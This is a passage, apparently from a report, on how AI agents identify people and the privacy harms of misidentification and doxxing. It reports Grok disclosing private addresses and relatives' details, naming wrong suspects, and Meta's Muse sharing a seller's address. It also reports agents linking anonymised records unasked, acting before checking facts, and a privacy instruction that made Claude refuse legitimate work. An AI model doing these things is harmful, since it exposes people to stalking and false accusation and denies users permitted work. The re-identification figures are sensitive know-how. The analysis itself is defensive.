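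The clinic should also check the correction on people it did not use to fit the curve. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a test of matching names from the Mongol world, takes a similar precaution by never splitting a historical person between the development and test sets. To show with 95 percent confidence that answers above some cut-off are right at least 99.8 percent of the time, the clinic would need about 1,500 such answers in a row without a mistake.

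## When looking a person up is itself the harm

An agent that gets better at finding people also gets better at finding those who don't want to be found. Doxxing, which means exposing someone's identity, address or other private details without consent, does harm even when the agent identifies the right person. A stalker who asks for a woman's address gets what he wants only if the agent identifies her correctly. If it identifies the wrong person, it sends him to a stranger's home.

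### Grok's answers to 33 names

In late 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, appeared to reveal a celebrity's home address on the social network X (Wilkins, *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*). Futurism, the technology site that reported the incident, then tested whether Grok would do the same to people who aren't famous by giving it the names of 33 private individuals in December and asking for their addresses (Dupré, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*).

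Ten answers contained the person's current home address, seven an old home address and four a work address. In a dozen cases, Grok gave addresses and other details of somebody else. It refused outright once. (These counts add up to 34, so at least one name must fall into two groups.)

When asked about one person, Grok often exposed several by listing people with similar names, each with a supposed home address, and then asking for more information to refine the search. Without being asked, Grok also gave phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives, and one answer named several of a person's children.

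Futurism tested only 33 names, so the true rate at which Grok gave current home addresses could be anywhere from about 17 to 47 percent. But Grok withheld an address only once, which leaves little doubt that it had almost no working safeguard. Better matching would have spared the strangers in the dozen wrong answers, but it would also have exposed more of the people Futurism asked about.

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all declined comparable requests, citing privacy. xAI's terms of service forbid "violating a person's privacy", but that rule applies to users and did not stop Grok from answering. The company's published description of Grok's safety filters did not list requests for personal information among the harmful requests to block. xAI did not respond to Futurism's questions.

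One defence of Grok is that people-search websites already sell most of this information, generally without breaking federal privacy law. Harrison Dupré replies that those sites are cluttered and hard to use, while Grok quickly combined their data with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. The information was technically available before, but the effort of finding it gave people some protection.

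### Later checks on the chatbots

Nobody appears to have repeated the 33-name test, and xAI does not appear to have announced a fix. The later checks are much smaller.

Justin Sherman, a scholar at the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address. All four refused, he reports in *Dear Chatbots* (2026). He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could find one. Gemini recommended particular people-search sites. ChatGPT described the kinds of places to look and named companies only when he asked for them. Sherman's questions did not name anyone, and the chatbots might have responded differently to a request with a real name.

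*ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes how a journalist asked five chatbots for his own phone number in May 2026. Claude, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok refused, and Grok still refused when he claimed that it was a matter of life and death. ChatGPT gave him an old number and an old address, apparently from a public-records request he had made in 2016. When he asked for another number in California, it gave him one belonging to a different man with the same name.

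xAI may have changed Grok since December, but one journalist's phone number can't establish that. Grok also recognised that Novak was asking about himself, which it could not have done with the names in Futurism's test. Firmer evidence may come from the University of Washington, where researchers are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026). Until then, a company that deploys an agent has to test its own product with real names (those of consenting staff, for example), and test it again after each model update.

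### Strangers named in viral images

On 7 January 2026, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in bystanders' videos, so X users asked Grok to remove it. Grok generated an unmasked face, and the image spread together with a name whose origin is unclear. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that people directed their anger at at least two men with that name, including a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The shop owner had never been to Minnesota. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

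Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that an enhanced face may look clear but be "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification". An invented nose and mouth are as likely to resemble a stranger's as the officer's, so resemblance to the picture is not evidence of identity. The shop owner looked like the generated picture, which probably made the false name more convincing.

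In July 2025, Grok linked a woman in a video screenshot to an X account and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. It went on to make antisemitic remarks about the surname on the account. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from as early as 2021, four years before the floods. The account seemed to have nothing to do with the woman. Checking the video's date would have disproved the accusation without identifying her.

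Similar errors followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. CBS News found ten Grok posts that named the wrong suspect before the real suspect's name was public. NDTV reported that Grok had named a 77-year-old retired banker living in Toronto and had wrongly cited CNN and the New York Times as its sources. Google's AI Overview wrongly identified the FBI's person of interest as a man who had asked Kirk a question just before the shooting. A sheriff's office in Utah reposted an AI-altered FBI photograph that distorted the suspect's face and clothing. After the Bondi Beach shooting in Australia that December, AFP reported that Grok had mistaken an image of the man who disarmed an attacker for one of an Israeli hostage.

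In the first hours after an attack, the culprit's name may not appear in any report. The names a search finds belong to witnesses, victims and people caught up in rumours, so the right person is probably not among the candidates. An agent should then say that no reliable source has named anyone. Reported misidentifications don't give an error rate, because journalists noticed the conspicuous ones and nobody counted the correct answers.

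### Agents that link records without being asked

An agent can also identify someone as a by-product of other work. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called InferLink. Each case had two invented tables of ten people, one of them anonymised, with exactly one person in both. The researchers kept the tables the same, changed the user's request, and measured how often each model identified the shared person.

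| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who appears in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person in the anonymised table | 72% | 85% | 98% |
| Ordinary analysis, with an added privacy instruction | 5% | 0% | 7% |

Matching people across the two tables was often unnecessary, though a model could reasonably have thought it was part of the job because the ordinary questions required both tables. GPT-5 rarely identified anyone and still scored 0.87 out of 1 for completing these tasks, compared with 0.97 for Claude 4.5.

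The privacy instruction lowered the models' scores on ordinary tasks by 0.05 to 0.10. When the user asked for a particular person, Claude 4.5's score dropped from 0.99 to 0.45, because it also refused legitimate parts of the work.

Ko and colleagues also repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without customers' names. The agents received a few of one person's ratings, with some scores and dates slightly altered, and had to find that person's record among 1,000 others. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 found it 53.3 percent of the time. The statistical method from the original 2008 attack found it 56.0 percent of the time, or 60.2 percent with a more tolerant setting for dates. With eight ratings, both agents and the older method exceeded 97 percent.

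Only one of the two models beat the older method when evidence was scarce. More importantly, the agents needed only general instructions in plain language, whereas the older attack required experts and a custom method. However, the right record was always in the pool, which is often not the case in real searches.

In a third test, researchers gave an agent 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006, and it identified ten people whom they could confirm. They had chosen histories rich in clues, so this is not a typical rate. Attaching a name to a history links that person to every search in it, including those about an illness, a debt or a family crisis.

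### Naming people from their movements

Phone-location data raises the same problem, because a phone usually spends the night at its owner's home. For *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of location data around their real homes and workplaces. An agent system then tried to name each volunteer from public sources. It named 19 and was right about 18. The researchers judged that 25 of the volunteers were identifiable at all, and the system correctly named 72 percent of those.

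Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost an average of $2.24, or about $5.35 per correct name. In 2007, a researcher identified about 5 percent of 172 drivers from GPS tracks and a telephone directory. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data in different countries, but the cost of identifying someone no longer protects many people whose location data is for sale.

The 95 percent precision is based on only 19 names, so the true figure could be as low as 75 percent. The one wrong name is the kind of error that links weeks of one person's movements to a stranger. The system named nobody for 14 of the 16 people the researchers considered unidentifiable, but this caution did little for the privacy of the people it could identify. For two volunteers, it found the right name but left it out of its verdict because the evidence seemed too weak. For two more, it found the right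 household, which revealed at least the surname. Anyone who could read the system's working notes would have learned these details.

### How checking an identity adds to the intrusion

In the earlier national search, learning the person's town raised the match probability from 38 to 98 percent, but it also meant finding out where they lived. To rule out namesakes, an agent also has to learn something about people who have no connection with the task. Each additional identifier therefore tends to reduce the risk of a false match and make the search more intrusive.

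The cost rule can count this intrusion as part of c, the burden of a check. Suppose the clinic's agent has five candidates for one test result and searches the web for each one's birth date and address. If the intrusion does 10 units of harm per person and staff time adds 2, then c is 52. A check is worthwhile for the clinic only when c is below 47.6, so the agent should not check this way. Phoning the intended patient on the number already in the record and asking for a birth date still has a burden of about 2 units, and the clinic learns nothing it didn't already know.

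An agent becomes more confident of a person's identity by comparing details, and it can often do this without collecting new ones, so the conflict is less severe than it first appears. The agent can ask the person directly, or ask a record holder whether a birth date matches and receive only a yes or no. The record holder must limit attempts, since anyone who could keep guessing would find the birth date of a person under 55 within about 20,000 tries. Afterwards, the agent can record that the dates matched and delete the birth date itself.

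These methods don't help when the agent can't contact the person and has only web pages to go on. It must either build a more detailed profile of the person or remain unsure. An agent inviting someone to a school reunion should accept the uncertainty and stop searching sooner, but a more intrusive search may be justified to warn somebody about a contaminated medicine.

### Separate limits for searching, confirming and disclosing

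A single required confidence can't govern the whole process, because searching, confirming and disclosing do different kinds of harm.

Before an agent searches for someone, it has no candidate and so no match probability to compare with a threshold. The limit on the search has to depend instead on its purpose and on how much the agent will collect about everyone who turns up. For example, a user who needs a plumber's business number has given no reason to look up the plumber's relatives.

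The agent can privately contact someone to confirm their identity even if the probability that they are the right person is fairly low, provided that the message would reveal nothing important to a stranger. But any message is dangerous for some people, such as a woman whose violent partner reads her email.

An agent should disclose information about a person only if the probability that it has identified them correctly reaches the required level, and the disclosure would still be justified if the agent were certain of the identity.

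### When more certainty makes disclosure worse

The original cost rule assumes that acting on the right person does good. For a disclosure, let B be the benefit to whoever asked, D the harm to the right person and H the harm to a stranger if the match is false. The expected result is then

p(B − D) − (1 − p)H

If disclosing information about the right person would do more harm than good, no match probability can justify the disclosure. If that net harm is greater than the harm of a wrong match, greater certainty makes the expected result worse. Suppose revealing a woman's address to the former husband she is hiding from would do 20,000 units of harm, and sending him to a stranger's home would do 2,000. With no legitimate benefit, the expected harm is 11,000 units if the agent is 50 percent sure the address is hers, and 19,100 if it is 95 percent sure.

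An agent rarely knows why someone wants an address. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 1,000 comes from a person who would use the address to do 100,000 units of harm, while every other request brings 50 units of benefit. The average harm per request is then 100 units and the average benefit is just under 50, so the agent should refuse them all, even though 999 out of 1,000 people asking are harmless. For an office address on a company's own website, the harm would be close to zero.

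An agent should also not expose a pseudonymous critic, however sure it is of the match. Readers can usually judge the criticism without knowing who wrote it, while the critic could lose a job or face harassment. The threat is realistic, since Du, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* that agents could use activity on pseudonymous platforms to infer personal details that were sensitive and useful for identifying people.

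The harm can follow quickly. In February 2026, Grok reportedly gave out, without being asked, the legal name and birth date of an adult performer who worked under a stage name. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443* (2026) records her statement that impersonation accounts and stolen content under her legal name then appeared online. Nothing in the report suggests that Grok had the wrong person.

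A strict rule also protects people who use pseudonyms to threaten or defraud others. But their victims can ask a court to order the platform to reveal the account holder. A judge can examine the evidence and may let the account holder object, whereas an agent usually hears only from the person making the request. The agent can help a victim save the threatening messages and prepare a complaint without naming anyone.

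### Journalists, banks, families and courts

Refusing every personal search would also do harm. After the Minneapolis shooting, the Department of Homeland Security declined to name the officer, but several news organisations did. Officials had said that a car dragged the same officer in an earlier incident, and the details matched a court filing that named him. The public has a strong interest in knowing which official killed someone and a much weaker one in knowing where he lives, so whoever deploys an agent should set a separate disclosure rule for each detail. Journalists also need to search to confirm names before they publish, and a ban would obstruct these checks, which prevent false accusations.

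Fraud checks need even less disclosure. A bank can check an applicant's details against a trusted record and get back only a yes or no, without giving anyone's address to another customer.

A person whose relatives are looking for them may not want to be found. The Red Cross, which traces relatives separated by war, disaster or migration, asks for the person's consent before passing on their whereabouts. An agent can do the same, because a violent relative posing as a sister may be as convincing as a real sister.

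The case for disclosing an address is stronger when someone needs to serve legal papers. A court generally needs proof that the right person received them, so forwarding an email may not be enough. But an abuser can start a lawsuit to discover an address. An agent could release the address only to a process server (someone who delivers court papers) whose appointment and case it has verified. A court can also keep the address confidential or permit delivery by another method.

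### Limits of the safeguards

A refusal doesn't always protect the person being looked up. In a later test by Futurism, Grok declined to help a user meet an athlete at his private home but still gave information about the house and where he lived. A filter therefore has to check the rest of the answer too. If an agent refuses only after finding an address and otherwise reports no result, an abuser can infer from a refusal that the address can be found. The agent should give the same reply in both cases.

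**Withholding candidate lists.** Grok's lists of namesakes exposed people nobody had asked about. An agent can withhold the list and ask the user for a distinguishing detail, such as the school where the two met. It should not ask, "Is she the one in Leeds?", because that reveals a town. A determined user could still try one detail after another until the agent accepted one, so the agent needs to limit attempts here too.

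The agent, or an organisation it works with, can forward a message and let the recipient decide whether to answer. Similarly, many US states give survivors of domestic abuse a substitute address and forward their post. Forwarding keeps the person's address private, but a message from an abuser can itself be frightening. The recipient should therefore be able to block further messages, and the sender should not learn whether anything arrived.

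**Limits on data brokers.** Sherman argues that a paper record in a government office differs greatly from a searchable one that a broker sells for a few dollars. To get the paper record, a person has to know roughly where someone lives and visit the office. Abusers have used people-search brokers for decades, and at least some of the home addresses Grok gave out came from a broker. Limiting what brokers sell would therefore protect people from every chatbot, including those without safeguards. But California's deletion platform helps only residents who make a request, and brokers may keep information that governments have made public. Sherman doubts that AI companies will support stricter limits, because their businesses depend on collecting public data.

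### What the law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data as personal if somebody is reasonably likely to be able to identify the person it concerns. Thees and colleagues argue that cheap agents strengthen the case for applying this standard to location data that brokers call anonymous. Companies would then need a legal basis to process such data. The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity, so it may not apply to someone who privately looks up a former partner. The company that runs the chatbot does not get that exemption.

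Doxxing laws mostly concern the person who obtains or spreads the information. Since January 2024, Dutch law has made it a crime to obtain or share someone's personal data in order to frighten them, cause them serious nuisance or seriously obstruct their work. Australia's 2024 offence depends instead on whether a reasonable person would consider the publication menacing or harassing. The United States has no general federal law against doxxing, though one federal statute protects certain people, such as jurors, witnesses and federal officers. In Illinois, victims can sue a person who published their details with intent to harm them, and in some cases a person who recklessly ignored the danger.

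These laws are hard to apply to a chatbot's answer. A user who asks for an address has not published it, and prosecutors may be unable to prove what the user intended until something worse happens. The software has no intent, so a case against its developer would have to depend on what the company knew or ignored. Data-protection law is easier to apply to the developer, because a regulator can act without proving that anyone meant harm. But a fine or a court order usually comes months later, and by then the person whose address was given out may already have had to move.

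## What the agent should do when it is not sure enough

If the match probability falls in the review band and the purpose justifies a search, the agent should check further before it acts. The order matters, because a check through the wrong channel can seem to confirm a mistake. The agent should:

1. Write down who the user wants and where each detail came from. It can then compare candidates with the request itself, instead of with a profile pieced together from search results.
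2. List every candidate who still fits, and allow for the possibility that the right person is not among them. New evidence may fit someone else equally well.
3. Find the detail that best separates the candidates. One detail on which they differ is more useful than ten that they share.
4. Ask the user, if the user is likely to know that detail. This is usually quick and involves no outsider.
5. If the user doesn't know, confirm through a channel already tied to the person, such as the phone number in their file.
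6. Begin with a reversible step that discloses nothing, such as preparing a draft or scheduling a payment for the next day. A mistake that comes to light overnight then does little harm.
7. Stop if doubt remains, and tell the user which detail is missing. A bare "not found" would tempt the user to loosen the search.

An agent can't confirm that it has found the right person by calling a phone number from the same search. Suppose it has picked the wrong Daniel and calls the number on his web page. He will truthfully confirm that he is Daniel and works where the page says, even though the user meant someone else. A number that the right Daniel gave the user last year doesn't depend on which web page the agent chose. But that number may be out of date, so the agent should also ask whoever answers for a detail, such as their birthday. Asking "Is your birthday 4 March?" is a poor test because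 an impostor or a distracted stranger can simply agree.

Agents often act before they have finished checking. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 131 tasks that each called for one action, such as refunding a duplicate charge. In 37 to 67 percent of the cases where the agents acted, they had not yet established all the necessary facts. Once they had the facts, nine of the ten combinations completed the task correctly at least 93 percent of the time. In a further test of three agents, the researchers made a decisive record unavailable, and the agents still acted in about half the tasks. Few of these tasks depended on a person's identity, but an agent that refunds a charge without checking that it is a duplicate may also act toward a person without checking who they are.

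### Choosing the question worth asking

A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the agent does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard formula from decision theory:

net value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result without asking − c

Here c is the burden of the question, including any intrusion. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, updates its probabilities, and stops when no remaining question has a value above zero.

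Suppose a doctor tells the clinic's agent to email a test result to a patient, and two patients fit equally well. As before, the right email does 50 units of good, the wrong one does 1,000 units of harm, and asking a question does 2 units of harm. If the agent doesn't ask, it should send nothing, because a guess would do 475 units of net harm on average. The agent has time to ask for either the patient's town or middle name, but not both, and the two patients' records differ on each.

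| Question | Doctor knows the answer | Answer fits only the right patient | Answer fits only the wrong patient | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 90% | 80% | 0.2% | 32.2 |
| Middle name | 20% | 95% | 0.1% | 7.3 |

The percentages are invented. For the town, the net value is 0.9 × (0.8 × 50 − 0.002 × 1,000) − 2, or 32.2. The middle name is better evidence when the doctor knows it, because people move house more often than they change their middle names. But the doctor usually doesn't know it, so asking for the town is worth more than four times as much as asking for the middle name. If both patients lived in the same town, asking for the town would be worth −2, however well the doctor knew the answer.

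When a user will tolerate only a few questions, the agent should rank them by expected gain per unit of burden, which is 17 for the town and 4.7 for the middle name. Asking what the patient came in for might separate the two better, but it would raise c by bringing someone's medical history into the conversation.

Dong and colleagues tested the formula on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game that mixed animals with diseases, where a correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct animal, it scored 14.14 against 11.49 for an agent that asked until its confidence passed a fixed threshold. However, the method takes its probabilities from the language model, so if the model wrongly gives its candidate a 99 percent probability, the formula will assign almost no value to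 asking.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* observes that models without a measure of uncertainty tend to ask generic questions that yield little information. "Which Alex do you mean?" is one of these. Suresh Babu and Indukuri suggest asking whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success. That works in a company where all staff can see the directory. The agent should ask a member of the public an open question that reveals neither candidate, such as "Which town does Alex live in?"

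### Keeping the right person through a long task

An agent that has identified the right person may have to keep track of that identity over dozens of steps. Hogkinson, in *When AI Acts on the Wrong Identity*, warns that a language model may replace one valid identifier with another along the way, because it generates likely text when a database needs an exact match. Hogkinson works for Cisco and wrote the article for Splunk, which sells the kind of workflow software he recommends. He cites no error rate or specific incident.

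Independent research supports part of the warning. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* explains that training reduces a model's average error per token (a short piece of text), which does not guarantee that a long output will be an exact copy. In the *MCP-Persona* (2026) tests, agents often put a phone number where a user ID belonged, or made up an ID, instead of looking up the correct one. One agent had a colleague's ID for one messaging service but sent the message on another, to a recipient who did not exist.

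*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses a worse case from a simulated company. An agent altered the staff directory instead of searching it, messaged the wrong user and then spent 81 turns waiting. The duplicate name and the wrong recipient were both visible, but nothing in the system checked for them. None of this research measures how often an agent swaps one real person's identifier for another's. Lin and colleagues found high success rates once agents had gathered their facts, which suggests such swaps are fairly rare in short tasks.

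Small error rates add up over a long task. If a model miscopies a patient number once in 2,000 times and copies it 20 times, the chance of at least one error is about 1 percent. The agent can avoid most of this risk by keeping an identity record outside the model's own text, with four parts:

- the fixed identifier of the chosen record, which ordinary software copies from step to step
- each identifying detail, with its source and date
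- the doubts that remain, including candidates the agent has not ruled out
- the result of a fresh comparison, which software makes immediately before the action

For the fresh comparison, the software reopens the record under the identifier the agent is about to use and compares it with the original request. The comparison must include the detail that separated the candidates, because comparing names alone would miss a swap between two people called Maria Garcia.

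Lin and colleagues kept a similar record, called an evidence ledger, that ties each fact to the item it describes. An agent that reads $49.99 on one charge hasn't established the amount of another charge, even if the two are equal. The researchers used the ledger to grade agents, so their results don't show whether agents would make fewer mistakes if they kept one themselves.

The agent should record its doubts about a person's identity because they easily get lost. In another case from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a system merged an invented example with real observations, dropped its caveat and accepted the example as a test result. An agent summarising its earlier work can similarly turn "Probably the Maria in Pasadena" into "Maria in Pasadena".

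### A bill for Maria Garcia

Harris Health, a Houston hospital system, has 2,488 records under the name Maria Garcia. It normally identifies patients by name and birth date. If several patients share both, it also uses the medical record number, address or other information, according to its *Patient Identification*. Some of the 2,488 records are probably duplicates, according to *Advancing a Nationwide Patient Matching Strategy* (2018), so two matching records can belong to the same woman.

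Suppose a clinic handles billing for an imaging centre. A clerk uploads an invoice for a scan and tells the clinic's agent, "Send Maria Garcia a reminder." The invoice gives her name and birth date, but two patients share both. Patient 20417 lives in Baytown, and patient 20471 lives in Pasadena.

The agent first notes that it is looking for the woman who had the scan, and that everything it knows about her comes from the invoice. Each of the two candidates has about a 50 percent chance of being her. Suppose the reminder would do 20 units of good if it reached the right woman, and 200 units of harm if it revealed the scan and the debt to the other woman. If a check subtracts 2 units from the result, the agent should check when the probability is between 10 and 99 percent, act at once above that range, and drop the matter below it. Sending the reminder to both women would reach the right one,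 but it would do 180 units more harm than good.

The town is the clearest difference between the two records, so the agent asks the clerk whether any paperwork shows where the patient lives. The clerk is allowed to see both records, so the question exposes nothing new. But the only paperwork the clerk has is the invoice.

The agent then contacts the imaging centre through the billing address the clinic already uses. It gives the invoice number and asks whether that patient lives in Pasadena. The centre answers yes. With the figures from the doctor's example, this answer is 400 times as likely if the patient is 20471 as if she is 20417 (0.8/0.002). The probability of a match is now about 99.75 percent. The remaining expected harm is 0.5 units, less than the burden of another check, so the agent stops asking. It flags the two records as possible duplicates for staff to examine, but doesn't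 merge them.

Before anything goes out, software reopens the chosen record and compares the town. If the model had turned 20471 into 20417, the record would show Baytown and the software would block the message. The clerk then sees this request:

"Should I send a billing message to Maria Garcia, patient 20471, in Pasadena? Another Maria Garcia with the same birth date lives in Baytown. The imaging centre confirmed today that the Pasadena patient is the right one."

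The first message goes to the number on file and says only "Please call the clinic's billing office." The agent has established whose record it is, but the number may be out of date. When the patient calls, staff ask when and where she had the scan, because her birth date would not distinguish her from the other Maria Garcia.

If the centre had said that its patient lived in neither town, she might have moved, or she might not be in the clinic's records at all. The agent should then return the invoice to the clerk, note both possibilities, and send nothing.

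### What approval prompts show

Most agent products ask for approval before at least some consequential actions. ChatGPT's settings range from asking before every read or change to allowing all supported actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email, editing a record and making a purchase among the actions that may need extra review. The approval card describes the app and the proposed action, but OpenAI does not specify whether it shows anything that would distinguish the recipient from someone else with the same name.

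Mistral's agent Work stops and asks the user before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected system. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* tells users to verify the recipient before they click "Continue", which they can do only if they know what to look for. Choosing "Always allow" turns off the question for that function for the rest of the session. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the company's browser agent has three modes: it can ask before each action, screen actions automatically and ask only when needed, or skip approvals altogether.

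*User confirmation*, from the business software company Workato, describes a step that shows the user the exact values the agent is about to use and lets the user correct them. A user who knows the right email address would notice a wrong one, but the step would not help the clerk at the clinic, to whom 20417 and 20471 look equally plausible.

A prompt also does not help if the agent never shows it. According to Gear Live (2026), Meta says its personal agent, Muse, asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending mail or buying something. But *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge. The seller had not agreed to share the address, and checking the buyer's identity would not have prevented the disclosure, because nobody had confused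 the buyer with anyone else.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the content of a prompt matters. Its 80 volunteers saw requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the agent asked to send an approved auditor a file containing data the user had said not to share.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
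|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values the agent would use | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those values, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The study did not test namesakes, but a wrong recipient poses a similar problem, because the warning sign is often in an earlier step and not in the action.

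Fuller prompts also lead people to refuse more legitimate requests. If one request in 100 is forbidden, then at the study's rates, replacing the shortest prompt with the fullest would stop about 31 more forbidden actions per 10,000 requests, but also about 580 more legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile for medical records, especially if the user can try again, but not for lunch invitations. The study was too small to measure the loss of legitimate actions precisely.

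### Saving questions for the cases that need them

People stop reading prompts when they see too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The developer site Hyrax describes stronger evidence from a test in which people reviewing commands blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous ones early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic cited its data to support replacing manual approval with automatic screening, so it had an interest in the result.

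Some people turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Users often chose automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session.

Showing people fewer prompts doesn't by itself make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40 percent of those seven. People who saw only ten actions picked out by a model, including all seven, approved 46 percent of them.

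A third group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. Perhaps they felt that the rules had already protected them. The study suggests that a prompt has to give people a reason to look closely. It doesn't show that long sessions are harmless, because eighteen actions are probably too few for fatigue to set in.

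An agent can ask for confirmation only when more than one candidate remains and a mistake would matter. Suppose a clinic's agent sends 200 messages a week, and in six of them a second patient fits the request. A clerk who has to approve all 200 will soon approve them without checking, including the six. If the agent asks only about those six, it can show the clerk both patients and how they differ.

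The agent should also word its question so that a careless answer is less dangerous. A clerk can easily say yes to "Send to Maria Garcia?" even if the agent has the wrong Maria Garcia. Asking the clerk to choose between Baytown and Pasadena, with neither preselected, at least requires a decision. Similarly, in the trial of wrong-patient orders, typing a patient's details prevented more errors than clicking to confirm them.

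An agent should ask who the user means before it starts a task, not after it has drafted a letter, attached a file and booked an appointment for the wrong person. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that people who discovered an agent's error at the end of a task typically went through its history from the beginning to find the cause, then had to redo the work. The agent can save the user's answer for later tasks, but it should save the patient number with it, because the user may mean a different Maria Garcia next month.

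## Human review of a proposed match

An approval prompt relies on a person to notice when software has picked the wrong individual. Police have long relied on the same safeguard for face recognition, and lawsuits have revealed in detail how it can fail. Departments usually tell officers that a match is only a lead, which somebody must investigate before making an arrest.

As of June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union had counted at least 15 people wrongly arrested by police in the United States after false face matches, according to Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because people may never learn that a face search led the police to them. The count doesn't give a failure rate for human review, since nobody knows how many false matches officers caught.

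### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used fake IDs to commit a series of bank frauds around Fargo, North Dakota, and surveillance cameras recorded her. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the face on one of the fake IDs through facial recognition software, which returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo police shared the lead with Fargo police.

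Fargo's detectives assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures, but the Fargo police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted in March 2026 that it hadn't (MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026)). Anyone can put somebody else's photograph on a fake ID, so even perfect software searching with that photograph could have shown only whose face it was, not who the woman in the bank was.

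*Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) gives the police timeline. Fargo police sent their investigation to the prosecutor on 2 June. On 1 July the prosecutor issued charges, and a judge signed a warrant and authorised extradition. Officers arrested Lipps in Tennessee on 14 July. Zibolski at first defended the arrest by pointing out that the prosecutor and the judge had found probable cause, or enough evidence to justify charging her. But both were reviewing a case that started from one search, and neither could catch the detectives' mistake without asking which picture the software had searched for.

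Bank records that placed Lipps in Tennessee at the time of the frauds led to her release. Her lawyer told the prosecutor about new evidence on 12 December, and a detective interviewed her on 19 December, 158 days after her arrest. The prosecutor dropped the case within days. Fargo police had held the surveillance pictures all along. When they finally sent them to state analysts, their search returned other possible suspects, according to Particle News' *Fargo police tighten facial recognition use after wrongful jailing from AI match*.

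The false match caused only part of the delay. Tennessee held Lipps until October while it resolved alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. Fargo police say nobody told them until 5 December that she was in custody, and Zibolski said they could have resolved the case sooner if they had known (KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026)).

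Lipps is suing for $10 million. She alleges that the detective sought a warrant without a proper investigation, and that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on video. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The interim police chief told A&E that the first investigation "could have been more complete" but that prosecutors might refile the charges.

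### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the Kentucky ruling

On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and left when the teller refused. According to the resulting lawsuit, as summarised in *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face-recognition software. The software allegedly returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a different man's Facebook profile. At least one of the matches had to be wrong, and the lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer chose Osorio.

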